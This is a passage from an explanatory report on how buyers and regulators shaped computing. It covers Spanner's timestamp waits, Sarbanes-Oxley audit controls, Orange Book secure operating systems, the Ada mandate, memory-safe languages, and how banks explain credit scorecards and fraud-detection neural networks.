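Google's solution was to measure how wrong each clock might be. Its data centres have GPS receivers and atomic clocks, and a server that asks for the time gets an earliest and a latest possible value. Suppose a server's clock reads 100 milliseconds past noon and could be wrong by 4 milliseconds either way. The true time is between 96 and 104. To commit a transaction, the server does the following:

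1. It takes the latest possible time, 104, as the timestamp.
2. It waits until even the earliest possible time is past 104. If the uncertainty hasn't changed, that happens when its clock reads just over 108, about 8 milliseconds later.
3. It lets other transactions see the result.

When any transaction starts after step 3, the true time is already later than 104. Its server also picks the latest possible time, which can't be before the true time, so its timestamp must be later than 104. This works even if the second server's clock is slow.

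In Google's tests, the wait added about 5 milliseconds to a write, for a total of about 14. Transactions that involved many groups of servers took longer, averaging 151 milliseconds with 200 groups. More accurate clocks shorten the wait. If a clock is ever off by more than its stated limit, the order of transactions may be wrong, so Google removes machines whose clocks drift too fast.

The timestamps also help auditors, because a program can read the whole database as it stood at a chosen moment, with exactly the transactions that had committed by then. In 1981 Gray described a proposal by Dave Reed of MIT for a database that kept every old value, so that a user could see the books as they stood at the end of the year. Spanner allows this if its owner has chosen to keep the old versions.

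### Sarbanes-Oxley and the audit trail

Transactions do little to stop a dishonest company from falsifying its own records. Accountants at WorldCom, an American telephone company, recorded billions of dollars of running costs as investments, and a perfectly reliable database would have preserved those false entries. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the frauds at WorldCom and the energy company Enron.

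Section 404 of the act requires the managers of a listed company to assess every year whether its internal controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion. Most companies keep their accounts on computers, so auditors check how those computers are run, even though the section doesn't mention databases or logs. They ask who can change a payment record, whether the programmer who alters the accounting software can also install it, and whether the company can trace a published figure back to the transactions behind it.

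Compliance was expensive, and much of the money went on staff time, consultants and auditors. Companies mostly reconfigured the software they already had, and the databases underneath stayed much the same. Large accounting packages such as SAP's already had user permissions and could record changes. Companies switched these features on, took permissions away from people who had too many, and documented the results. Vendors also sold additional tools. In 2006 SAP bought Virsa Systems, whose software looked for conflicting permissions, such as an employee being able to both create a supplier and pay it.

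In 2019 Amazon began selling an alternative, QLDB, a database that never overwrote its history and let customers check mathematically that nobody had tampered with it. It followed the accountants' rule that Gray described. Amazon closed it in July 2025 and advised customers to move to PostgreSQL, an ordinary relational database. Microsoft offers optional tamper-evident tables in SQL Server, which a company can use for its ledger without replacing everything else. Apparently buyers wanted an audit trail, but few would change databases to get a stronger one.

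### What companies use now

Relational databases with transactions remain the usual choice for business records, but programmers don't necessarily use the strongest kind of transaction. PostgreSQL, Oracle and SQL Server all support stricter isolation, but their default is read committed, the level Gray argued against. On any of them, a program that reads the balance, checks it and then writes the new one can still pay out $160 from a $100 account. To prevent this, the programmer has to lock the record, put the check and the subtraction into a single command, or use serializable transactions, which the database will sometimes cancel, forcing the program to try again.

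## Defence computing: secure operating systems and the Ada language

The US Defense Department tried to set standards for the products it bought, whereas database vendors wrote most of the tests for their own. In 1983 it published a grading system for secure operating systems and began to require a single programming language, Ada, for new weapons software. Few buyers spent more on computing, but the department's own offices often bought other operating systems and software written in other languages.

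### Keeping secrets on a shared computer

Until the late 1960s, military agencies protected classified work by running it on computers in locked vaults. Time-sharing computers, which many people could use at once from distant terminals, made that harder. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* gives the example of the Air Force's Military Airlift Command, whose cargo and passenger flights were mostly unclassified but which occasionally had to keep a mission secret while using the same aircraft and crews. By 1970 it wanted a computer that could hold data on the secret missions while people without clearance kept using it for everything else. A government task force had just concluded that contemporary technology could not do this safely. In 1972 another panel estimated that doing without such computers cost $100 million a year.

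Engineers call this *multilevel security*. The usual version has two rules:

- A program may read data at its own level of secrecy or below.
- A program may not write to anything below its own level.

The ban on writing to lower levels protects against hidden code. Suppose an analyst with secret clearance runs a calendar program that someone has tampered with. While the analyst checks a date, the program tries to copy a secret report into an unclassified file. Under the ban, the operating system blocks the copy, and the analyst can't switch the rule off.

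Programs can also leak data without writing to a file, through what is called a *covert channel*. A secret program might fill the disk to signal a 1 and free the space to signal a 0, while an unclassified program keeps checking how much room is left. At ten signals a second, a page of 2,000 characters (16,000 binary digits) would take about 27 minutes. Engineers can slow covert channels but can rarely remove all of them while programs share a disk and a processor.

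### The Orange Book

The grading system was formally named the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, but most people called it the Orange Book after its cover. The Department of Defense (1985) gave it three purposes: to help users judge how far to trust a computer, to tell manufacturers what to build, and to provide a basis for purchase specifications. Manufacturers submitted products to the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), which placed each one in one of seven classes.

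| Class | Main requirements | Evaluations, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None; for products that fail the other classes | – |
| C1 | Users can keep others out of their files | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins, an audit log, and no remnants of deleted files in new ones | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels and the multilevel rules | 28 |
| B2 | A formal security policy, a clear internal structure and a search for covert channels | 6 |
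| B3 | A small security kernel that outsiders can analyse thoroughly | 5 |
| A1 | The same features as B3, with a mathematical proof of the design | 4 |

The counts come from Lipner and include repeat evaluations of new versions.

A security kernel is the part of the system that checks every attempt to reach data. No program may bypass it or tamper with it, and it has to be small enough to analyse. For A1, the supplier also had to do the following:

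1. Write the security rules as a mathematical model.
2. Write a formal specification of how the kernel responds to every kind of request.
3. Prove that the specification obeys the model, and use formal methods to look for covert channels.
4. Show by informal argument and testing that the code matches the specification.

The proof covered only the design, so a kernel with a valid proof could still contain programming mistakes. Early drafts had a higher class, A2, that extended the proof to the code, but the department left it out of the final version because the available tools could not handle programs of that size.

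The center's staff expected manufacturers to start at C2, add labels to reach B1, and then move up as customers asked for more. The staff called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels".

### DEC's VAX security kernel

DEC aimed directly for A1. Two of its engineers, Paul Karger and Steven Lipner, thought of the design in 1981. DEC had considered building a secure kernel with an imitation of VMS, its main operating system, on top. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, explains that the imitation would have cost about as much to develop as VMS itself, and DEC would have had to update it whenever VMS changed. The VAX computer's instructions were simpler and changed less often, so the engineers imitated the hardware instead.

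Their kernel divided one VAX into several virtual machines, each with its own secrecy level and its own copy of VMS or DEC's version of Unix. An intruder could take over the operating system in an unclassified virtual machine and still not reach the secret ones. Partitions in aircraft computers later kept programs apart in a similar way.

The engineers gave up features to keep the kernel simple. Each virtual machine received a fixed block of memory when it started, because moving memory to and from disk would have added code to analyse. The kernel still had 48,785 executable statements, arranged in layers that could not call the layers above them. Colleagues reviewed every change, however small, and a set of command tests ran for 30 hours every two weeks. About 40 engineers and managers did their daily work on a VAX that ran the kernel, which DEC kept in a locked cage and off the company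 network.

Some commands, such as the one to delete one of the kernel's files, required confirmation. The user typed the command and pressed the Break key, which no ordinary program could intercept. The kernel then displayed what it was about to do, and the user typed Y to confirm. Hidden code could not complete these steps by itself or secretly change the command.

Depending on the workload, the system had between 30 and 90 percent of the capacity of an ordinary VAX running VMS. An earlier secure version of an IBM system had 10 to 50 percent of its ordinary counterpart's capacity. The comparison is rough because nobody had tuned the IBM version. When Karger and colleagues described the project in 1990, the formal specification was unfinished and the government's evaluation had only reached the design.

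DEC cancelled the kernel that year, after successful trials outside the company. Lipner, who managed the group, made the decision because he expected too few sales. The kernel ran on VAX models that were nearing the end of their lives. It had no Ethernet support, and it served users at terminals when customers were moving to workstations. DEC had plans to fix these problems but did not expect to earn back the cost. Some team members thought there were enough buyers.

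### What LOCK's assurance cost

The Logical Coprocessing Kernel, or LOCK, provides an unusually detailed record of what this kind of assurance costs. The National Computer Security Center started the project, and Honeywell won the contract in 1987. Two years later Honeywell turned the team into a separate company, Secure Computing. Development cost about $23 million by 1992. Government contractors have to account for their hours, so Smith (2001), in *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*, could separate the formal work from the rest. The team spent 64,448 hours on the security-critical software and another 37,581 on its formal specifications and proofs, an increase of

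37,581 ÷ 64,448 = 58 percent.

Together with the checks on LOCK's encryption software, the extra assurance raised the total hours for software development by 26 percent. Smith, who worked at Secure Computing, also recorded how the team found flaws in the multilevel security:

| Method | Share of flaws found | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|
| System specifications | 21% | 19% |
| Formal specifications | 25% | 27% |
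| Proofs | 25% | 8% |
| Matching specifications to code | 18% | 12% |
| Integration and testing | 11% | 34% |

The formal specifications, proofs and matching together found 68 percent of the flaws and took 47 percent of the effort. Proofs seem to find many flaws for the effort they take, but nobody can do them without first writing the specifications. The team had also tested LOCK only lightly, and when it tested a later version systematically, it found numerous flaws in the same security mechanisms.

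That later version was the Standard Mail Guard, which cost another $9 million and began carrying e-mail between secret and unclassified networks in 1994. Formal methods could have detected only 14 percent of the flaws found during the guard's development. Most of the other flaws affected functions outside the formal model, which covered secrecy but not, for example, whether the machine kept running. The guard also had to send approved messages from the secret network to the unclassified one, which multilevel security forbids. Its mail software therefore bypassed the multilevel rules, so at first the proof did not cover the job customers had bought the guard to do.

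LOCK ran at about 97 percent of the speed of its hardware maker's ordinary Unix system, with help from a separate processor that made the security decisions. But its designers had built it for text terminals and added networking only in 1992. Smith calls it "a solution looking for a problem". It never received an A1 rating, because Secure Computing could not afford to risk an evaluation of unknown cost. The company gave its specifications and proofs directly to customers, who used them in their own security reviews.

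### What agencies bought instead

Lipner counted 76 evaluations, 61 of them at B1 or below. The department's guidance did not recommend B1 systems for multilevel work, but most suppliers of multilevel systems went no higher. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original SCOMP, the first system with an A1 rating.

In 1987 the government adopted a less demanding policy, known as "C2 by '92", which required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. This had more effect, and the center completed 17 evaluations in 1994, up from two or three a year in the 1980s. Most manufacturers could reach C2 with their standard products, so agencies could comply without buying anything unusual.

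Agencies meanwhile bought ordinary personal computers and servers. To protect secrets, they ran a separate network for each level of classification and carried disks between them. Like the computers in the Boeing 757, the networks were physically separate, and an inspector could check much of that separation by following the cables. Agencies paid for this isolation by buying duplicate equipment, and they put up with the inconvenience.

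Suppliers complained that evaluations were slow and unpredictable. An early draft of the Orange Book named IBM's RACF security software as a candidate for C2, but RACF received only C1, apparently because it did not clear storage before reusing it. Evaluators also demanded design documents that the book did not clearly require for the lower classes. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. But delay can't explain SCOMP's poor sales, because SCOMP had its rating by 1985.

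Missing features help explain why American agencies bought so few B3 and A1 systems. SCOMP could not run software written for familiar operating systems, DEC's kernel lacked Ethernet, and LOCK lacked windows and graphics. Export controls also made B3 and A1 systems hard to sell even to NATO allies, which probably mattered to DEC, but they don't explain the low sales to American agencies.

The market for secure operating systems was too small to pay for their security features. *NetTop 8 Years Later*, which looks back on a later NSA project, describes the government market as "far too small" to influence successful commercial vendors. Ordinary systems improved while the secure ones were under evaluation, so agencies asked for strong security and then waived the requirement to get something newer and cheaper, and each waiver made the market smaller. When Honeywell considered a successor to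 SCOMP, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would add at most 5 percent to the market for a B3 system.

Lower prices might not have been enough, because multilevel systems were also frustrating to use. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, recalls one that the Pentagon used during the Vietnam War. It gave each new file the highest secrecy level of anything the user had opened in that session, and only people who could open all of those files could open the new one. As a result, users often created files that nobody else could read. A later Navy experiment found a multilevel e-mail system almost unusable. Businesses had even less use for secrecy labels. Banks, for example, worried more about unauthorised changes to data than about keeping it at the right classification level.

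### One language for the department

In the 1970s the department's programmers used at least 450 languages and dialects, many of them designed for a single project. Each needed its own tools and trained staff, and often only the contractor who had written a system in an obscure language could maintain it.

A working group formed in 1975 wrote requirements for a common language and revised them through several rounds of outside comment. Four teams then competed to design it. A French team led by Jean Ichbiah won in 1979, and the department named the language Ada after Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician. To prevent new dialects, it registered the name as a trademark and reserved it for compilers that passed a set of tests. (A compiler translates a program into instructions that the computer can run.)

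Ada makes programmers state their intentions so that the compiler can check them. A flight program might contain these lines:

```
type Feet   is range 0 .. 60_000;
type Metres is range 0 .. 20_000;

Altitude : Feet;
Reading  : Metres;

Altitude := Reading;
```

The compiler rejects the last line because it puts metres into a variable for feet. Many languages would treat both as plain numbers, and the aircraft would get the wrong altitude. Ada also raises an error while the program runs if a calculation produces an altitude of 70,000 feet, or if the program tries to access the eleventh item in a list of ten. A C program may instead read or overwrite whatever comes next in memory.

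Ada also helps programmers limit delays. An urgent task that steers a missile may need data that a minor logging task has locked. If a third task of medium importance interrupts the logger, the steering has to wait for both. Ada 95, the 1995 revision, lets a programmer run the logger at the steering task's priority while it holds the data, so the medium task can't interrupt and the steering waits only for the logger to finish with the data. The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997) compared Ada 95 with C, C++ and Java and judged it technically superior for critical real-time systems.

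A program that detects an error also needs instructions for handling it. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, an Ada program tried to store a number in a space too small for it. The program detected the error, but its designers had not provided a way to recover from it. Both guidance units shut down, and the rocket broke up less than a minute after launch.

### Did Ada reduce defects?

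The National Research Council found the available data too poor to measure the effect of a programming language, and it relied partly on its members' judgement. The best-known comparison came from Stephen Zeigler of Rational Software in 1995. His company had more than a million lines each of Ada and C in related products. Customers had found about one defect per 10,000 lines of Ada and about seven per 10,000 lines of C.

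Rational sold Ada compilers, so it had a reason to publish the result and programmers who knew Ada unusually well. Working methods can also make a difference of similar size. According to a cost model cited by the National Research Council, a good development process can produce a fifth as many defects as a bad one on a large program. The council also quotes the computer scientist Fred Brooks, who predicted in 1986 that Ada's greatest contribution would be the training programmers received when they switched to it. Zeigler's figures make it likely that Ada helped, but they don't show how much of the sevenfold difference came from the language.

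### The mandate and its waivers

The US Department of Defense ordered new weapons programs to use Ada from 1984 and extended the rule to most of its other software in 1987. Congress then passed a law requiring Ada for all the department's software "where cost effective" from June 1991. Officials could grant waivers, and projects could avoid the requirement by buying finished commercial products.

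The department enforced the rule unevenly. It had paid for LOCK, whose forerunner was called the Secure Ada Target, yet the LOCK team wrote its kernel in C. Project managers had good reason to want exemptions because they paid for Ada compilers and training up front, while any savings on maintenance came years later and usually went to someone else's budget.

The mandate reduced the number of languages. A survey in 1995 counted 37 in major use, and Ada was the most common in weapons. But early Ada compilers were late, expensive and often slow, and few commercial companies adopted the language. C and C++ had far more customers, so they attracted better tools and more programmers. Ada, like token bus, depended on one very large buyer in a market that had grown much larger than that buyer.

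Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary responsible for the department's computing, asked the National Research Council to review the policy. According to Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996), the council advised keeping the mandate for warfighting software and dropping it for applications that resembled commercial ones. The council also wanted the department to spend $15 million a year keeping Ada up to date. A marketing manager at Rational told the journalist John Keller that a looser policy might help Ada, because many engineers resented being forced to use it.

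Paige first recommended the council's plan, but in April 1997 he ended the mandate for warfighting software too. Project engineers could now choose a language case by case. The department closed its Ada office the following year. Engineers had written most of the software for the F-22 fighter in Ada, but for its successor, the F-35, Lockheed Martin mainly chose C++, with a long list of rules forbidding its riskier features. C++ programmers and tools were easier to find.

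Ada survived where customers had their own reasons to need its checks. Boeing's suppliers used it heavily in the 777, and it remains common in avionics, air traffic control, railway signalling and satellites. Suppliers in these industries have to show a regulator or a customer that their software works, as with DO-178C in aviation, and errors cost less to fix when the compiler catches them than when they are found in testing. These suppliers also keep products in service for decades, and if they rewrote the code in another language, they would have to repeat much of the work of showing that it works.

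### What the two efforts left behind

Lipner judges that the Orange Book did more harm than good because it drew researchers into multilevel models and suppliers into paperwork that customers did not value. He gives it some credit for making individual permissions and the other C2 features common, but isn't sure vendors needed government encouragement to add them. The ratings could also be narrow. In 1996 Windows NT's C2 rating covered only computers with no network connection and with their floppy drives disabled.

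An international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book in the late 1990s. In 2014 the body that runs the scheme in the United States decided that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost and moved to narrower tests of particular features.

The engineering ideas outlasted the ratings. LOCK's designers had developed *type enforcement*, in which a fixed table sets what each group of programs may do with each kind of data. For example, a media player might be allowed to open videos but not passwords, even if an attacker controls it. Secure Computing used the idea in a commercial firewall, and the NSA later built it into SELinux, an addition to the Linux operating system. Android has enforced SELinux rules on phones since 2014, without requiring owners to label anything.

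Proofs of code, which the department had considered too difficult for A1, became possible for small kernels. In 2009 Australian researchers proved that the C code of the seL4 kernel matched its specification. seL4 had about 8,700 lines, far fewer than DEC's kernel, and the project took around 20 person-years.

Ada also influenced other languages. C++ has a feature similar to Ada's generics, which let a programmer write a routine once and use it with many types of data. The hardware design language VHDL took much of its syntax from Ada. SPARK, a restricted form of Ada, lets engineers prove that a program will run without certain errors, and Nvidia has adopted it for some of the security software in its chips.

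### Memory-safe languages

The US government is again trying to influence which languages programmers use. Its main concern is memory errors, in which a C or C++ program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Attackers can often exploit these errors to take over a computer. Microsoft and Google have each traced about 70 percent of serious vulnerabilities in major products to them. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Go prevent most of these errors by checking the program when it is compiled or while it runs.

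In November 2022 the NSA advised organisations to move to memory-safe languages where possible, and a revised edition of the advice listed Ada as an example. The White House made a similar appeal in February 2024. Later that year the FBI and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, asked makers of software for critical infrastructure to publish a plan by 1 January 2026 for removing memory errors from existing products. The agencies exempted products whose support would end before 2030.

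These requests are voluntary, so the government has not had to run a waiver system like Ada's. They also leave the choice of language to the supplier. But a supplier that publishes no plan can still sell its software, and publishing a plan doesn't oblige it to rewrite anything. Old code is the main obstacle, and the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, has funded work since 2024 on translating C into Rust automatically.

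The clearest results come from companies that had started before the government asked. Google began writing new parts of Android in Rust and other memory-safe languages while leaving most of the old code alone. Memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20 percent in 2025. In December 2025 the developers of the Linux kernel made Rust, which had been experimental, a permanent part of the project. Rust's compiler does many of its checks before the program runs, so programmers can have memory safety with little loss of speed. Rust is also free, and it has many users outside government, which Ada lacked when the department made it compulsory.

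## Banking models: scorecards for loans, neural networks for fraud

Banks have used neural networks to detect card fraud since 1992, but for most of that time the same banks relied on much simpler formulas to decide who could borrow. Of the six cases, this one comes closest to a controlled experiment, because the same buyers chose a complex design for one job and a simple one for another. US law requires a lender to tell a rejected applicant the main reasons, but it usually doesn't require a bank to explain why it blocked a suspicious card payment unless the bank also closes the account or changes its terms.

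### Neural networks for card fraud

HNC Software, which later became part of the credit-scoring company FICO, introduced a fraud detector called Falcon in 1992. Falcon scores each card payment as it happens. If the score is high, the bank may block the payment or pass it to an analyst.

A neural network suits fraud detection because the signs of fraud depend on one another. A $900 purchase abroad is less suspicious if the customer bought a plane ticket last week, and a network can learn many such combinations from past payments.

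The analysts still needed to know what to look for in each case. FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* describes an add-on called Reason Reporter, for which the company filed a patent in 1996. During training, it sorts the values of each input into ranges and records the usual score for each range. Suppose a new payment scores 900, and its card has been used six times in the past hour. Payments on cards used that often usually scored about 870, while payments of that size usually scored about 300. Reason Reporter gives the six uses as a reason because 870 is closer to 900.

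Banks therefore wanted explanations even where no law required them. But they accepted approximate ones, and they kept the neural network.

### How fraud differs from lending

The duty to explain is only one of several differences between the two jobs:

| | Card fraud | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| When the bank learns the outcome | Usually within weeks, when the customer disputes a payment | Often after a year or more |
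| Cost of a mistaken refusal | A delayed purchase, which a text message can often put right | The applicant may lose a house or a car, and the lender loses a good customer |
| Missing outcomes | Few, because the bank can ask the customer about a blocked payment | Many, because the lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid |
| How fast patterns change | Quickly, because thieves adapt | More slowly, mainly with the economy |

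The slow feedback is a serious problem for complex models. In *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, McBurnett, Turner and colleagues wait two years to see which borrowers default. They also need a month of data for the inputs and preferably another year for testing, so the oldest records are at least three years old when the model goes into use. A network that has learned patterns peculiar to those records may already be out of date.

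Lenders also have fewer failures to learn from. According to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), fewer than 10 percent of borrowers worldwide fall behind on their loans, and most banks aim for a much lower share. A lender's records cover only people it has approved.

Most of these differences would favour neural networks for fraud even if the law were the same for both jobs, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the law.

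### The duty to give reasons

A 1976 amendment to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires lenders that reject an application or cut an existing customer's credit to give the "principal reasons" or tell the person how to get them. If lenders used a credit score in the decision, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires them to disclose the main factors that lowered it.

The reasons have to be specific and accurate. A lender can't simply say that the applicant's score was too low, but it doesn't have to explain how or why each factor mattered. Regulators discourage lists of more than four or five reasons because applicants may find them confusing. The notices are meant to expose discrimination, help people correct errors in their credit files and show them how to improve their chances next time.

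Neither law requires lenders to use a particular kind of model. Lenders had used scorecards since the late 1950s, well before the duty existed, because a scorecard was quicker and more consistent than a loan officer's judgement. But scorecards turned out to make the reasons very easy to produce.

### How a scorecard produces its reasons

A scorecard gives an applicant points for each factor and adds them up. Suppose a lender uses three factors and requires 150 points:

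| Factor | Applicant's points | Maximum | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| Credit use | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Account age | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| **Total** | **125** | **230** | **105** |

The lender rejects the application and ranks the factors by points lost, a method engineers call "points below maximum". Credit use comes first, then payment history, then account age.

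Most modern scorecards come from logistic regression, a statistical method that multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of default. The points lost on an input are then

weight × (best possible value − applicant's value).

Even a simple scorecard doesn't have a single correct list of reasons, because their order depends on the comparison. FinRegLab notes that official guidance suggests measuring an applicant against the average for all applicants, or against people who only just passed. If the average applicant scores 95 for payment history, 40 for credit use and 35 for account age, this applicant is 35 points short on payment history and 20 short on credit use, so payment history now comes first. The guidance allows other methods if they give substantially similar results, and both methods would put these two factors on the notice.

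### Why a neural network is harder to explain

In a neural network, an input's effect on the score can depend on the other inputs, so it has no fixed point value. Suppose a late payment alone lowers a score by 40 points and heavy credit use alone lowers it by 20, but the two together lower it by 100. For an applicant with both, a table of points can't show how many each one took off.

Knight (2020), in *AI and Machine Learning-Based Credit Underwriting and Adverse Action Under the ECOA*, called such models "fundamentally irreconcilable" with the duty to give reasons, and wanted Congress or the regulators to relax that duty. Knight thought most applicants would not understand the real reasons. Lenders and their suppliers instead found two ways to use machine learning and keep the duty: restricting what the models could learn, and developing methods for working out the reasons afterwards.

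### Restricting the model

A *monotonic constraint* lets an input push the score in only one direction. For example, a larger overdue balance can lower the score or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Many lenders use models made of decision trees, each of which sorts applicants with a series of yes-or-no questions. While building such a model, the training program rejects any question that would give a larger overdue balance a better score.

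Without the constraint, models sometimes learn strange rules. McBurnett and colleagues, who work for the credit bureau Equifax, trained an unconstrained neural network on subprime car loans. Because several of its inputs overlapped, the network gave people higher scores when they had larger amounts overdue, which a lender could hardly give as a reason on a notice.

The constraint can also keep a model from capturing a real pattern. FinRegLab explains that people who use a moderate share of their available credit tend to be safer borrowers than people who use almost all or almost none of it. A model that must treat higher use as riskier would miss the risk among people who use almost none. Removing the constraint would let the model catch both groups, but the reason "credit use too high" would be false for an applicant who lost points for using too little. Some lenders therefore create separate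 inputs for high and low use, each with its own reason.

Lenders can also limit the depth of each tree, meaning the number of questions in a row before it gives a result. A tree two questions deep can combine only two inputs at a time. If every tree has just one question, the inputs never interact, and the lender can add up the trees' results and write them as a table of points. The model is then a scorecard again, although a computer, rather than an analyst, has chosen the points from the data.

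Supporters call heavily restricted models "inherently interpretable", because the reasons come directly from the model's own calculation. They may still involve complicated mathematics.

### Calculating the reasons afterwards

An early alternative was to train a simpler *proxy model* to imitate the complex one. The lender made the decision with the complex model and used the proxy to explain it. FinRegLab says practitioners now widely reject this for notices because the proxy's reasons for an applicant's low score can differ from the complex model's.

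Many lenders have moved to *Shapley values*, which come from a branch of mathematics concerned with dividing a joint payoff fairly. For the applicant with a late payment and heavy credit use, the calculation considers the two problems in both possible orders:

| Order | Late payment | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment first | 40 | 60 |
| Heavy use first | 80 | 20 |
| **Average** | **60** | **40** |

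The averages add up to the full 100 points, and the late payment is listed first on the notice. With 20 inputs there are more than two quintillion possible orders, so software uses shortcuts or estimates. As with a scorecard, the lender also has to choose whom to compare the applicant with, and many lenders choose approved applicants.

Complex models often have many inputs that measure nearly the same thing. In an example from FinRegLab, the four largest values all concern late card payments, counted over different periods and kinds of card. A notice listing the top four would give the applicant the same reason four times. If the lender first adds those four values together, the notice can also mention heavy credit use, large unsecured balances and a recent bankruptcy. But broad groups can hide what the model is doing, so lenders have to decide how much detail to keep.

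### Testing whether the reasons are faithful

A faithful explanation names the inputs that actually changed the model's score. FinRegLab describes a test that grew out of its earlier research with Stanford economists:

1. Take a rejected applicant whose notice would list late card payments.
2. Replace the late-payment figures with those of a strong applicant, and leave everything else unchanged.
3. Score the altered application.
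4. Check that the score improves and that late payments move down the list of reasons.
5. Repeat the test with factors that did not make the notice. On average, changing those should help less.

In the research with Stanford, only some tools reliably identified the inputs that mattered for individual applicants. Many tools that used Shapley values did well. The test has limits because risk often shows up in several related inputs at once. Someone who pays late may also have large balances, so changing only the late payments creates an applicant unlike most real borrowers.

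Equifax, which sells a constrained neural network called NeuroDecision, has published more dramatic figures. McBurnett and colleagues compared the network's reasons with those from a logistic regression proxy and found that the reasons, or their order, differed for 95 percent of consumers. People who scored 400 on the network scored anywhere from 348 to 563 on the proxy. This supports FinRegLab's view of proxies, although Equifax had a commercial interest in the result.

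A second Equifax figure is weaker evidence for the company's argument than the overdue balances. The reasons from NeuroDecision and from an unconstrained network differed in content or order 99.79 percent of the time. But the two networks score people differently, so each set of reasons could be faithful to its own network. Each reason could also come from any of 56 inputs, which makes an exact match unlikely. No explanation tool can fix the problem with the overdue balances, because a perfectly faithful explanation of the unconstrained network would have shown some customers that owing more had helped them.

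FICO, also a vendor, compared Reason Reporter with LIME, a popular tool that makes many small changes to a case and finds which ones move the score most. On a sample of likely frauds, the two tools gave the same top three reasons in 11 percent of cases and shared two of the three in 53 percent. FICO's experts preferred their own product. They complained, for example, that LIME attributed a high score to declined PINs when there had been none. LIME may have listed that input because a declined PIN would have changed the score sharply, but that would not explain why the score was already high.

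### How much accuracy lenders gave up

In Equifax's tests, the constraints reduced ranking accuracy very little. The company built two models from the records of 45,000 customers of a European lender and compared their Gini coefficients. This coefficient measures how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. An unconstrained tree model with 80 inputs scored 0.424, and NeuroDecision, with 30 inputs, scored 0.421. At those scores, the unconstrained model would correctly rank a borrower who defaulted against one who did not 71.2 percent of the time, and NeuroDecision would do so 71.05 percent of the time.

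It is less clear how much accuracy machine learning adds to an ordinary scorecard. *When we don’t want to know*, a KMWorld magazine column, reports that FICO built prototype credit scores with machine learning. Andrew Jennings, a senior executive, said the difference from the hand-built scores FICO sold was insignificant, but the column gives no figures.

FinRegLab, by contrast, says research shows that machine learning has significant value in lending. More accurate predictions could let lenders approve more people who would repay and lose less on those who would not. These benefits depend on the model working as well on new borrowers as on old records. McBurnett and colleagues report that every unconstrained network in their comparison was performing worse than NeuroDecision within a few months of going into use, though this is again the vendor's own finding.

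The gains may be greatest for people whom traditional scores serve badly. In 2020, about one in eight American adults had too little credit history for the most common scores. Machine learning can help lenders assess these people from bank account records, although lenders can also use those records in an ordinary regression.

### The rules in 2026

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, wrote its April 2026 framework with banks, so the framework mostly reflects the views of large lenders. It reports that some banks have begun adapting their procedures for machine learning in lending. Most lenders combine restrictions on the model with explanations calculated afterwards. Banks train their lending models offline and test each new version before using it, much as aviation authorities expect of AI in aircraft. They don't widely use generative AI to decide on loans because they don't believe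 they can manage the risks, although they buy language models for other work.

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued supervisory guidance known as SR 11-7. It called for banks to document their models, have independent staff challenge them and keep checking their performance. The written guidance was flexible, but many banks built large departments to follow it.

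The regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains the main changes:

- The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.
- It covers only "complex" quantitative methods, and leaves out simple arithmetic and most fixed rules.
- Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it.
- Generative AI and AI agents are outside its scope because they are new and changing quickly.

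The regulators also withdrew their 1997 guidance on credit scoring. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the new text puts less weight on whether the people who check a model are organisationally separate from those who built it. Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

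Meanwhile, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79 percent of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for state examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

The OCC began to fill the gap for generative AI and agents on 4 November, when its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for examiners. "Super intelligence" is the government's new name for AI. The framework (OCC, 2026) suggests judging a system more by the harm it could do and how freely it can act than by how advanced it is. A simple program that can move money may therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated one that only drafts documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory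 Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no enforceable requirements for banks.

Lenders must still give reasons despite these changes, because acts of Congress require it. In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew two circulars on how this duty applies to complex models, but the reasons must still be specific and accurate whatever model a lender uses.

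### How much was preference and how much was law

The duty to give reasons is a plausible cause of the original split between fraud and lending, since it applied to loans and generally not to blocked payments. Equifax designed NeuroDecision specifically to produce usable reasons. Discrimination law also encouraged lenders to choose every input by hand, since a network might use a proxy for race or sex without anyone noticing. SR 11-7 can't have caused the split, because it appeared 19 years after Falcon, and it covered fraud models too.

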